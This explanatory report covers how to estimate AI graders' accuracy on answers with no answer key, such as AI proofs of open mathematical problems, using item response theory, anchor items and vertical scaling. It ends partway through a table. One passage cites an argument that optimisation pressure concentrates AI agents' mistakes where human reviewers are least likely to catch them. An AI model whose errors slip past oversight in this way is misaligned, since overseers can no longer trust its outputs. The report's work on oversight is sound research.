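# Estimating how accurate graders are on answers too hard to check

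## What it means to calibrate a grader without an answer key

A grader is a person or an AI model that judges whether an answer is correct, or how good it is. Calibrating a grader means finding out how often its verdicts are right. Testers usually do this with an answer key, a trusted record of which answers are correct. They give the grader answers that the key covers and count its mistakes. But some answers have no key, and AI systems have begun to produce many of these, including proofs of open mathematical conjectures. One proposal for estimating a grader's accuracy on such answers comes from educational testing, where programmes place tests of different difficulty on a single scale to compare the pupils who took them.

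### From keyed benchmarks to open problems

OSVerify, an AI grader for mathematical proofs, shows why calibration without an answer key is needed. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which one component searches a proof for possible errors and another decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They tested the grader on benchmarks where they already knew which proofs were valid, and set the rejection threshold so that it rejected no more than 5% of the valid ones. At that threshold, the best version rejected 90% of the invalid proofs of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, but only 62% of those in a research-level set.

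The group then used OSVerify on proofs that had no answer key. OSVerify reported mistakes in all 11 of a batch of OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also passed proofs of three open conjectures connected with the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, and experts confirmed those proofs too. These results are impressive, but they don't show what share of bad proofs OSVerify passes at this level, which could be 10%, 38% or more. The benchmark figures also come from a different version of the grader, because the group chose weak underlying models for the benchmarks and switched to frontier models for the research cases.

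In a larger trial, mathematicians marked the answers that a grader had passed. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a mathematics research agent with a built-in verifier, on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's questions (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The team could not have marked 700 answers by hand, so they used the verifier to narrow them to 212. The mathematicians could give a definite mark to 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had evidently meant.

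Aletheia had done far better on questions with known answers. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of the answers it returned were right at olympiad level, and more than 82% on a set of PhD-level exercises. The underlying model was different for the Erdős problems, so the comparison is rough. Still, using the 82% figure to estimate accuracy on those problems would have given a number about fifty percentage points too high.

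### Hard to solve and hard to check

Some open problems have answers that are very hard to find but easy to check once found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems of this kind. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a proof that passes the check settles the conjecture. Other problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a short program can test. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, though, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, and Lean can help only where someone can write the statement in its terms. A formal checker also verifies only the statement as written. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 were valid solutions to a reading of the problem that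 missed its point, and a checker would have accepted formal proofs of those misread statements too.

Experts can check some hard answers, but only with a lot of work. First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and its organisers must repeat that work for every new system. An answer key is therefore available for only a small number of such answers. These answers are valuable for testing any method of estimating a grader's accuracy, because experts can check them afterwards and compare the estimate with the grader's actual accuracy.

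The remaining case is an answer that no available person can check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers outputs whose quality is knowable in principle but which come from a model more expert than its human judges. Its example is code that those judges cannot assess just by reading it. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems under these conditions scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure on AI agents concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, hiring more reviewers of the same kind would produce a longer answer key that still misses the same kinds of mistakes.

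### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A judgement item is a question and one candidate answer, which a grader must accept or reject. One question can produce many judgement items, some easy to judge and some hard. A keyed item is a judgement item whose correct verdict the testers know.

Two numbers describe a grader's performance on a set of keyed items. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A third number, the base rate, describes the items themselves: it is the share of the answers that are correct. The user of a grader usually wants to know something else again, namely how many of the accepted answers are correct. That is precision, and it depends on all three:

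precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

If a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 grades 1,000 answers, of which 20% are correct, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore 69%. If its specificity were 0.6 instead, it would still accept 180 correct answers but also 320 wrong ones, and its precision would be 36%. The measured figures for OSVerify imply a similar gap. If one proof in twenty were valid and the grader accepted 95% of valid proofs, its precision would be about 32% with the specificity measured on the Putnam problems and about 12% with the specificity measured on the research-level set.

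Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. In the example it falls from 90% to 66%, yet a grader that rejected everything would score 80% and never find a correct answer. Nie and colleagues object to accuracy for this reason, since valid solutions to research problems are rare. They count instead how many accepted answers an expert must read for each correct one:

1 + ((1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)) / (base rate × sensitivity)

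The reciprocal of precision is the average number of accepted answers for each correct one among them. For a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of incorrect ones, it is 1.4 when 20% of all answers are correct and 6.4 when 2% are. A grader can also have high accuracy while rejecting most correct answers. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of unsolved questions, reports that in tests with an answer key, one AI validator was right 84% of the time but accepted only 14% of the correct answers.

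The same arithmetic applies to Aletheia's results, because 96%, 82% and 31.5% are all precision figures. A verifier whose sensitivity and specificity stayed at 0.9 would produce all three if the base rate of correct answers fell from 73% to 34% to 5%. The fall in precision is therefore equally compatible with a verifier that judged the Erdős answers as accurately as ever but received a smaller share of correct ones, and with a verifier that got worse. Marks on the accepted answers aren't enough to tell which happened. To estimate sensitivity, in particular, someone has to read the answers that the verifier rejected.

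In tests of *QED* (2026), an AI system that writes proofs for open problems, a verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. That is good evidence of high precision on research mathematics, though a grader with a true precision of 84% would still get 17 out of 17 about one time in twenty. We can't tell from these 17 proofs how many of the other 197 were correct.

Where the error rates are known, they can be put to use in reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against reporting the raw share of answers that an AI judge accepts: a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers will accept 30% of a batch containing no right ones. The relation, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, is

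accepted share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

and solving it for the base rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

base rate = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction at scale. It measures an AI classifier's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 keyed pairs and uses both rates for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that they stay constant across the whole set. That assumption is reasonable when the keyed pairs resemble the rest, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the rest are harder. Suppose testers measure both rates at 0.9 on easy items, but on hard items specificity is 0.6 and sensitivity is still 0.9. If 20% of the hard answers are correct, the grader accepts half of all the hard answers, and the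 corrected estimate of the base rate is 50%. The testers need a way to estimate how the rates change as items get harder.

### Item response theory

Educational testers face a similar difficulty with pupils. A score of 70% on an easy test and a score of 70% on a hard one mean different things, and a percentage alone cannot separate the pupil from the test. Item response theory (IRT), which most large testing programmes now use, is a family of models built to separate them. Each test-taker has an ability and each item a difficulty, both of them numbers on the same scale, and together they give the chance of a right response. The simplest version comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

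P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. These probabilities depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and two tests analysed separately give two scales with unrelated zeros. This model and related ones assume that a single ability drives all the responses, that the chance of success rises with ability, and that among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*).

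The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a number *a* for each item that sets how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty))). The higher *a* is, the more steeply this chance rises with ability around the item's difficulty. When *a* is low, even strong test-takers miss the item fairly often.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor *c*, because someone who knows nothing can still pick the right option. The probability of a correct answer is P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty))). The floor is about 0.25 for a question with four options. For a grader that must accept or reject, guessing at random gives 0.5.

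| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch | Two-parameter, *a* = 2 | Three-parameter, *a* = 1, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

### Graders as test-takers

The proposal is to treat graders as test-takers and the answers they judge as test items. A grader gets an item right when it correctly accepts or rejects the answer. Difficulty in the formula then means how hard it is to tell whether a given answer is correct (judging difficulty), not how hard the question is to answer (solving difficulty). Testers fit the model to items with known correct verdicts, link the easy ones to harder items, and use the curve to estimate the grader's expected accuracy at higher difficulties.

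For example, under the Rasch model a grader that is right on 88% of items at difficulty 0 has an ability of 2. Its expected accuracy is 73% at difficulty 1 and 50% at difficulty 2. If the grader were equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, and 20% of the answers were correct at each level, its precision would fall from 65% to 40% to 20%. At difficulty 2, the user would do as well by picking answers at random.

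Researchers have already done this on items with an answer key. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 AI models grade students' short answers to science questions from two expert-labelled datasets. They treated each student response as an item and fitted a Rasch model, with an extra term for graders that do unusually well or badly on a particular question. Estimates of the graders' abilities from separate halves of the responses correlated above 0.99, while estimates of difficulty from separate halves of the graders correlated at about 0.79. Models whose accuracy fell steeply with difficulty on one dataset also tended to show a steep fall on the other (a correlation of 0.84), which is some evidence that a grader's curve may carry over from one set of items to another.

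On the hardest fifth of one dataset, however, the most robust of the models that Cong and colleagues examined in detail graded 17% of responses correctly, and the weakest 2%. Guessing blindly among the five labels would give 20%. The scores are low partly because the researchers ranked the responses by how often these same graders got them wrong. But some of the errors were systematic, as the models tended to grade hard, partly correct answers as correct. A grader can do worse than chance on answers that look better than they are, and a statistical model with a guessing floor rules that out by assumption.

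Other researchers have applied IRT to AI systems for different purposes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a version of IRT for graded scores to test whether seven AI judges stay consistent when the prompt changes and whether they agree with human ratings. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks, with the AI models as the test-takers.

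Cong and colleagues had an expert label for every response. For items harder than any with an answer key, the proposal needs a link that puts them on the same scale as the keyed items, with the same zero. Testing programmes usually get this link from anchor items, which appear on both tests. The proposal also needs a measure of difficulty for items that nobody has marked, whereas IRT normally infers difficulty from how many test-takers got the item wrong. Finally, the curve that fits the keyed items must keep its shape for the harder ones.

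## How anchor items put tests of different difficulty on one scale

Linking is any method of relating scores on one test to scores on another. Testers can use it to predict a person's score on a test that person has not taken, or to make the two tests' scores comparable. The most demanding goal is to equate two tests, so that it makes no difference which one a person took.

### Predicting, aligning and equating

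Suppose the same pupils take an easier test X, with a mean score of 60, and a harder test Y, with a mean of 40. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8. To align the tests, testers match each score on X with the score on Y that lies equally far from the mean, counted in standard deviations:

aligned score = mean of Y + (SD of Y / SD of X) × (score on X − mean of X)

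A score of 80 on X then corresponds to 60 on Y. A prediction also takes the correlation into account:

predicted score = mean of Y + correlation × (SD of Y / SD of X) × (score on X − mean of X)

The predicted score on Y for the same pupil is 56, because a very high score is usually partly luck. The prediction can't be reversed, since a pupil who scores 56 on Y has a predicted score of about 73 on X, not 80. Alignment works in both directions, but it doesn't guarantee that one score predicts the other. A tester could align even two columns of random numbers. Moses reports a recommendation to align two different tests only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At 0.866, knowing one score halves the typical error in predicting the other.

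Equating also aligns scores, but the converted scores must be good enough to stand in for real ones. Moses lists six requirements:

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying ability.
- Pupils take both tests under the same conditions.
- Both tests are highly reliable, and equally so. On a reliable test, a pupil would get nearly the same score on another version.
- Equity: for a pupil of any given ability, it makes no difference which test they take.
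- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group of pupils the testers use to calculate it.
- Symmetry: the conversion from Y to X exactly reverses the conversion from X to Y.

Even two versions of the same exam rarely meet all six perfectly. Tests of clearly different difficulty fail on equity, because a test is most precise for pupils whose ability is close to the difficulty of its items. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an ability estimate (its typical margin of error) is roughly

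standard error = 1 / √(sum of P × (1 − P) over all items)

where P is the pupil's chance of success on each item. For a pupil with an ability of 2, a test of 20 items at difficulty 2 has a standard error of 0.45. With 20 items at difficulty 0 it is 0.69, and at difficulty −2 it is 1.7, because the pupil gets almost everything right and one slip changes the estimate a lot. So it does matter to this pupil which test they take. Testers can still put both tests on one vertical scale and compare the pupils who took them, but as Moses points out, scores from different levels of such a scale are not interchangeable.

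Someone who relies on a grader needs to predict how accurate it will be on hard items from its results on easier ones, and doesn't need interchangeable scores for that. Testers normally base such a prediction on people who have scores on both tests, but no grader has scores on items without an answer key. An IRT curve can still give a prediction, but it depends heavily on the model and on the link between the tests.

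### Two groups and an anchor test

When two groups take two different tests, the gap between their average scores reflects both the ability of the groups and the difficulty of the tests. To separate these effects, testers often use a design with nonequivalent groups and an anchor test. Group P takes test X, group Q takes test Y, and both take the same anchor items. If the anchor items are equally hard for people of the same ability in either group, any difference in performance on them comes from the groups' abilities. After adjusting for ability, the remaining difference between scores on X and Y comes from the tests' difficulty. The SAT, an American college admissions test, first used anchors in this way in 1941.

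The anchor items can be part of each test or a separate section. Moses advises testers to choose items that represent each full test in content and average difficulty, and to put them in similar positions in both tests. The traditional minimum is 20 items or 20% of the test. Pupils shouldn't be able to recognise a separate anchor section, because they may not try as hard on questions that don't count.

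With IRT, testers often begin by fitting the model to each group's responses separately, which they call separate calibration. To fix the zero and the unit of each scale, the software usually sets the group's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The average pupil in group Q therefore gets an ability of 0 on Q's scale, even if group Q is much stronger than group P.

Each anchor item now has two difficulty estimates, one on each scale. If the model holds, the two sets of estimates differ only by a stretch, A, and a shift, B, apart from sampling error. Testers estimate these linking constants from the anchor items and then use them to convert all of group Q's results:

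ability on P's scale = A × ability on Q's scale + B

difficulty on P's scale = A × difficulty on Q's scale + B

discrimination on P's scale = discrimination on Q's scale / A

The guessing floor stays the same, and so does every predicted chance of success.

The simplest way to find the constants is the mean-sigma method, which matches the mean and the spread of the anchor difficulties:

A = SD of anchor difficulties on P's scale / SD of anchor difficulties on Q's scale

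B = mean anchor difficulty on P's scale − A × mean anchor difficulty on Q's scale

Suppose three anchor items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on P's scale and −0.8, 0 and 0.8 on Q's scale. Then A is 1.25 and B is 1. The average pupil in group Q has an ability of 1 on P's scale, one standard deviation above the average in group P. An item with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1 on Q's scale has a difficulty of 3.5 and a discrimination of 0.8 on P's scale. The model therefore gives the average pupil in group P a 6% chance of getting this item right, even though nobody in that group has tried it. The proposal for graders relies on the same kind of inference.

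The mean-sigma method uses only the difficulty estimates, so one badly estimated anchor item can distort the result. It can also treat two estimates as different when they hardly differ in practice, because different combinations of difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor can give almost the same curve over the range where most pupils lie. Characteristic-curve methods compare the curves themselves. Haebara's method chooses A and B to minimise the squared gaps between each anchor item's two curves, summed over all the items and a range of abilities. Stocking and Lord's method first adds up all the anchor items' curves, which gives the expected score on the whole anchor at each ability, and then minimises the squared gaps between the two totals. An anchor item that seems too hard can therefore cancel out one that seems too easy, which Haebara's method doesn't allow. *A Didactic Approach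 to the Use of IRT True-Score Equating* (von Davier and Wilson, 2005) describes equating with Stocking and Lord's method as common practice in this design.

Concurrent calibration needs no linking constants. Testers put all the responses into one table, with a row for each pupil, a column for each item, and a blank wherever a pupil did not take an item. They then fit a single model to the whole table, giving each anchor item the same difficulty in both groups but letting the groups differ in ability. *IRT Linking and Equating* (2018) lists a third method, fixed calibration, in which testers keep the anchor items at their old values while estimating values for the new items.

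*Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) reports that concurrent calibration gives more stable links when the IRT model holds, but that several studies found separate calibration more accurate when the model doesn't hold. Separate calibration also lets testers compare the two estimates for each anchor item and spot any item that behaves differently in the two groups. This makes it a good starting point for graders, since it isn't yet clear that one ability explains their verdicts on both easy and hard items.

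### A vertical scale for grades 3 to 6

Testers can build a vertical scale by joining several of these links in a chain. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, does this with simulated pupils, whose true abilities are available for comparison. The simulation has 50 items of gradually increasing difficulty and 1,000 pupils in each of US grades 3 to 6. Each pupil takes 20 items, and each pair of neighbouring grades shares 10. True mean ability rises by 0.8 from grade 3 to grade 4, by 0.6 from grade 4 to grade 5 and by 0.4 from grade 5 to grade 6.

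| Grade | Items taken | Mean raw score out of 20 | True mean ability | Estimate from chained links | Estimate from concurrent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–20 | 10.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 11–30 | 10.52 | 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 21–40 | 10.29 | 1.4 | 1.384 | 1.380 |
| 6 | 31–50 | 9.74 | 1.8 | 1.785 | 1.781 |

The raw scores show almost no growth because the tests get harder as the pupils get better, so pupils in every grade get about half the items right. The growth is visible only in the shared items. When Briggs fits the Rasch model to each grade separately, every grade has a mean ability of zero, and the ten items that grades 3 and 4 share have difficulties 0.816 lower on grade 4's scale than on grade 3's. That difference is the linking constant B. The constant A is 1 because the Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

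The same calculation gives constants of 0.567 for grades 4 and 5 and 0.401 for grades 5 and 6. To put grade 6 on grade 3's scale, Briggs adds all three constants, which gives 1.785. The estimated gains are close to the true values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Concurrent calibration gives almost the same estimates, at 0.813, 0.567 and 0.400.

Briggs's simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Briggs generated the responses from a Rasch model and gave each shared item the same difficulty in both grades. Real pupils and graders may not fit the model as well.

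### How errors build up along a chain

Each link has some random error, because testers estimate it from a limited number of pupils and items. In Briggs's example, the errors in the three gains are about +0.016, −0.033 and +0.001. They partly cancel, so the estimate for grade 6 is only 0.015 too low. If the errors are independent and about the same size, the standard error grows with the square root of the number of links:

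standard error of the chain = standard error of one link × √(number of links)

A bias that pushes every link in the same direction grows much faster, because nothing cancels:

bias of the chain = bias of one link × number of links

If each link has a standard error of 0.05, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.10 and a chain of nine has 0.15. If each link instead has a bias of 0.05, the total bias is 0.20 after four links and 0.45 after nine. If the hardest items look 0.45 easier than they are, the Rasch model would predict 61% accuracy for a grader whose true accuracy on those items is 50%.

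More pupils and more anchor items reduce random error but not a constant bias, which can arise if anchor items work differently in the two groups. Testing programmes therefore check for drift over time. Moses describes a study that found drift in both the verbal and mathematics scales of the SAT between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new version to four old ones. Averaging four independent links of equal precision halves the random error, and a link that differs from the other three is easy to spot. However, if all four share the same bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

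Concurrent calibration removes the separate linking steps, and Briggs writes that it avoids the build-up of linking error. But grades 3 and 6 still have no items in common, so any comparison between them depends on the pupils and items in between. An anchor item that works differently in two grades will still distort the result.

Some programmes avoid the chain. Tong and Kolen describe a design in which pupils in every grade take both the test for their own grade and a common scaling test that covers material from all the grades. The Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, an American school testing programme, use this design. In another design, testers randomly assign pupils to the test for their own grade or a neighbouring grade. This doesn't require shared items, but it still needs a chain to connect distant grades. Both designs give pupils many questions that are too hard or too easy for them, which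 makes the designs less practical in schools.

### Using the same test-takers instead of the same items

AI models can take every test at every level, so the models themselves can link the tests. Testers call this common-person linking. If the same models have a mean ability of 0.3 on one scale and −0.7 on another, with the same spread on both, adding 1 to every value on the second scale aligns it with the first.

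Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used this approach to build short tests that adapt to each AI model's ability. They first needed the difficulty of every item in five benchmarks, and they had results from more than 3,000 AI models that had answered all of them. Li and colleagues point out that testing people on every item is rarely possible, because people get tired, run out of time and improve with practice. Fitting a three-parameter statistical model to a whole benchmark would have taken too much computing, so they split each benchmark into 6 to 50 sets of at least 100 items and fitted each set separately. They then aligned the sets with the mean-sigma method, matching the mean and spread of the AI models' abilities.

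This was a fairly easy case for linking, because the sets came from the same benchmark and the same models had answered all of them. A harder test was whether the item estimates would work for new models. On ARC, a benchmark of science questions, the group left out all 321 models in the Mixtral family and estimated the items from the rest. With the strictest setting, the average error in predicting a model's score on the full benchmark was 4.4 percentage points for the Mixtral models, compared with 3.2 points for a random selection of models. The error was also 4.4 points when the group estimated the items from models released before May 2024 and tested the estimates on later ones, so the estimates carried over quite well to new models. The group also checked whether model rankings carried over between related benchmarks. Rankings on high-school and college chemistry questions had a correlation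 of 0.904 when models were ranked by ability, compared with 0.439 when they were ranked by raw accuracy. A ranking shows which models are likely to do better on the other set, but not how many questions each will get right.

The research group Epoch AI has linked whole benchmarks of very different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula much like the two-parameter IRT model, but with a benchmark in place of each item:

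expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they range from very easy to very hard, scores rise gradually as models improve, and the slope is low.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because a model helps to link benchmarks only if it has scores on several. They fixed the zero and the unit of the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

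The scale held up well in several checks. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed the results very little. So did requiring less overlap between benchmarks, although more models then had unusual estimates. When the group dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared capability with the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long people need for them. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. This suggests that the scale measures something fairly general, but it does miss some differences between models. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

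The results are less certain for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are, because few models had done well on them. When scores are close to zero, even a large change in difficulty has little effect on the expected score. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a model whose ability is two units below the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 0.25%, and a model three units below has 0.01%. These scores are hard to tell apart, but one unit is nearly two years of progress at the rate the group measured.

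The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve, but the two can give different predictions for benchmarks that are much too hard for a model. Their method also uses only the average score on each benchmark, so it can't show how difficult individual questions are. For graders, testers would need a separate verdict on each judgement item and an answer key to mark it against.

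### Answer keys at every level

Schools have an answer key for every item at every level, and they can find pupils for whom the items are neither too easy nor too hard. In Briggs's example, testers estimate the difficulty of the grade 6 items from the marked answers of sixth-graders, who get about half of the items right. If the key to items 41 to 50 were missing, testers could still place the sixth-graders on the scale using items 31 to 40, which fifth-graders also take. But they couldn't estimate the difficulty of the last ten items from the pupils' answers, because they couldn't tell which answers were right.

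Testers have the same problem with a grader's verdicts on answers that nobody can check. They can collect as many verdicts as they like, from any number of graders, but they can't mark those verdicts right or wrong. They may not even know whether any grader, human or AI, can judge those answers better than chance.

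## How vertical scales go wrong

Even when every item has an answer key, a vertical scale can give the wrong distance between two levels. If the anchor items are easier for the higher group for some reason other than ability, the linking constant includes the difference. Under the Rasch model,

estimated gain = true gain + average extra easiness of the anchor items for the higher group

If the true gain is 0.5 and the anchor items are on average 0.3 easier for the higher grade, testers will report a gain of 0.8.

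### Anchor items from the higher or the lower grade

Tests for neighbouring grades can share items written for the higher grade, the lower grade, or a mixture of both. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) compares these options using data from i-Ready Diagnostic, a mathematics test, in grades 3 to 7. Growth between grades looked much larger with higher-grade items than with lower-grade items, and mixtures gave results in between. The paper also examines whether items kept the same difficulty in both grades, and whether the harder of two items in one grade was the easier one in the other. The higher-grade items appeared less trustworthy as links between grades.

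One likely reason is that fifth-graders have had lessons on fifth-grade topics and most fourth-graders haven't, so a fifth-grader may do better on those items than a fourth-grader with the same general ability. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the scale is for. The higher-grade items measure growth well if growth means learning the new year's topics, but they exaggerate it if growth means improvement in an ability that both tests measure.

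Florida's testing programme found the same pattern in 2001, when it built vertical scales for reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 10. *Technical Report on Vertical Scaling for Reading and Mathematics* (Hoffman, Wise and Thacker, 2001) describes how pupils in each grade were given items from the tests of neighbouring grades. About 10,000 pupils answered each of these items. The table gives the average share of correct answers in five of the 14 links between neighbouring grades.

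| Link | Higher-grade items: younger pupils | Higher-grade items: older pupils | Lower-grade items: younger pupils | Lower-grade items: older pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grades 4 and 5 | 68% | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| Reading, grades 8 and 9 | 73% | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Mathematics, grades 4 and 5 | 56% | 78% | 53% | 65% |
| Mathematics, grades 5 and 6 | 64% | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| Mathematics, grades 6 and 7 | 50% | 63% | 39% | 50% |

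In all 14 links, the older pupils had a bigger lead on the higher-grade items than on the lower-grade items. Their average lead in reading was 11 percentage points on the higher-grade items and 2 points on the lower-grade items. In mathematics it was 13 and 7 points. In four links, the older pupils did worse than the younger ones on the lower-grade items.

The choice of anchor also changed how spread out the pupils seemed. When Hoffman and colleagues linked the grades with higher-grade items only, the spread of ability shrank between grades 3 and 10, by 48% in reading and 52% in mathematics. With lower-grade items only, it grew by 80% and 53%. A reader of the same test results could therefore conclude either that weaker pupils were catching up or that they were falling further behind.

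The Florida team gave both sets of items equal total weight, assuming that the true gains lay between the two estimates. This works well if the two biases are about the same size, but the team had no way to check that. Even after the change, sixth-graders scored slightly lower than fifth-graders in mathematics. Testers who use hard proofs to link older and newer AI graders would run a similar risk, because the newer graders may have had more training on that kind of proof.

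### The same items in a different test

Hoffman and colleagues suspected that tiredness, not teaching, caused the problem in Florida. The borrowed items always came at the end of the test, so fifth-graders met the fourth-grade items when they were tired, while fourth-graders met them earlier. This would make the older pupils look worse on the fourth-grade items and the younger pupils look worse on the fifth-grade items. State officials reviewed the items and found no support for a curriculum explanation. Many lower-grade items were also harder than the higher-grade ones for pupils in both grades, which made that explanation less likely. Still, every item that changed grade also changed position, so the results can't fully separate the effects of grade and position.

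A better-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know. Average reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so sharply between 1984 and 1986 that NAEP's researchers doubted the result. The two surveys shared many questions, but NAEP had changed the booklets they appeared in and the time allowed for them. In 1988 the researchers gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups of pupils and found that the changes explained much of the apparent fall.

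The remedy is to keep the anchor's position, timing and surrounding items the same. For an AI grader this would include the prompt, since the grader may judge a proof differently if it comes after twenty others or if the instructions are reworded.

### Stretching and compressing the scale

The unit of a vertical scale depends partly on choices testers make when they analyse the results. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) used item-level results from Colorado reading tests taken from 2003 to 2006 by two cohorts, one in grades 3 to 6 and the other in grades 4 to 7. They built eight scales from these results by varying the IRT model, the linking method and the way of estimating each pupil's ability. Some combinations stretched the scale and others compressed it, so the pupils' growth looked different even though their answers were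 the same.

The simulation by Briggs described earlier shows how this can happen. The true standard deviation of ability was 1 in every grade. Briggs estimated ability with a common method that pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, and got standard deviations between 0.83 and 0.92. Briggs also tried a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1925, which works directly from the proportion of pupils who get each shared item right. In that example, fourth-graders were 0.8 ahead of third-graders on the IRT scale but only 0.34 ahead on Thurstone's. Both scales are valid but use different units.

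Researchers have argued for decades about scale shrinkage, a kind of compression in which pupils' scores become less spread out in higher grades. Wendy Yen, Gregory Camilli and others reported on it in the 1980s and 1990s. Shrinkage could mean that weaker pupils are catching up, but it could also come from the scaling. The stretch constants multiply along a chain, so small errors in the same direction build up. In Florida's final reading scale, the constants averaged about 0.966 per link, so after seven links the spread was 22% smaller in grade 10 than in grade 3.

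More recent evidence suggests that vertical scales do not generally show shrinkage. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared the scales of 16 US states for grades 3 to 8. The spread of scores trended down in 9 states for reading and in 5 for mathematics, and most of the decreases were very small. Briggs and Weeks also found little sign of shrinkage in their eight scales.

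Dadey and Briggs found that growth in mathematics from grade 5 to grade 6 ranged from 0.06 to 0.84 standard deviations across states. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between schools, but a fourteenfold difference in one year's learning is hard to believe. The features they could identify, such as the IRT model and the time of year of the test, explained little of the variation, and many states had not documented their other choices well. Two teams analysing the same graders' verdicts could likewise report quite different gaps between performance on easy and hard items.

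### A curve of the wrong shape

The Rasch and two-parameter models use a symmetric curve. The chance of success approaches 100% above an item's difficulty in the same way that it approaches 0% below it. But suppose an item has three steps, and a pupil must get all of them right. If the steps are equally hard and independent, the chance of success on the item is the chance of success on one step, cubed. The logistic positive exponent model, developed by the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima, allows for curves like this by adding an exponent *k*:

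P = [1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))]^*k*

When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary two-parameter model. The table compares a curve where *k* = 3 and *a* = 1 to an ordinary curve with the same midpoint and the same slope at that midpoint.

| Ability relative to the point of 50% success | Curve with *k* = 3 | Ordinary curve |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 90% | 92% |
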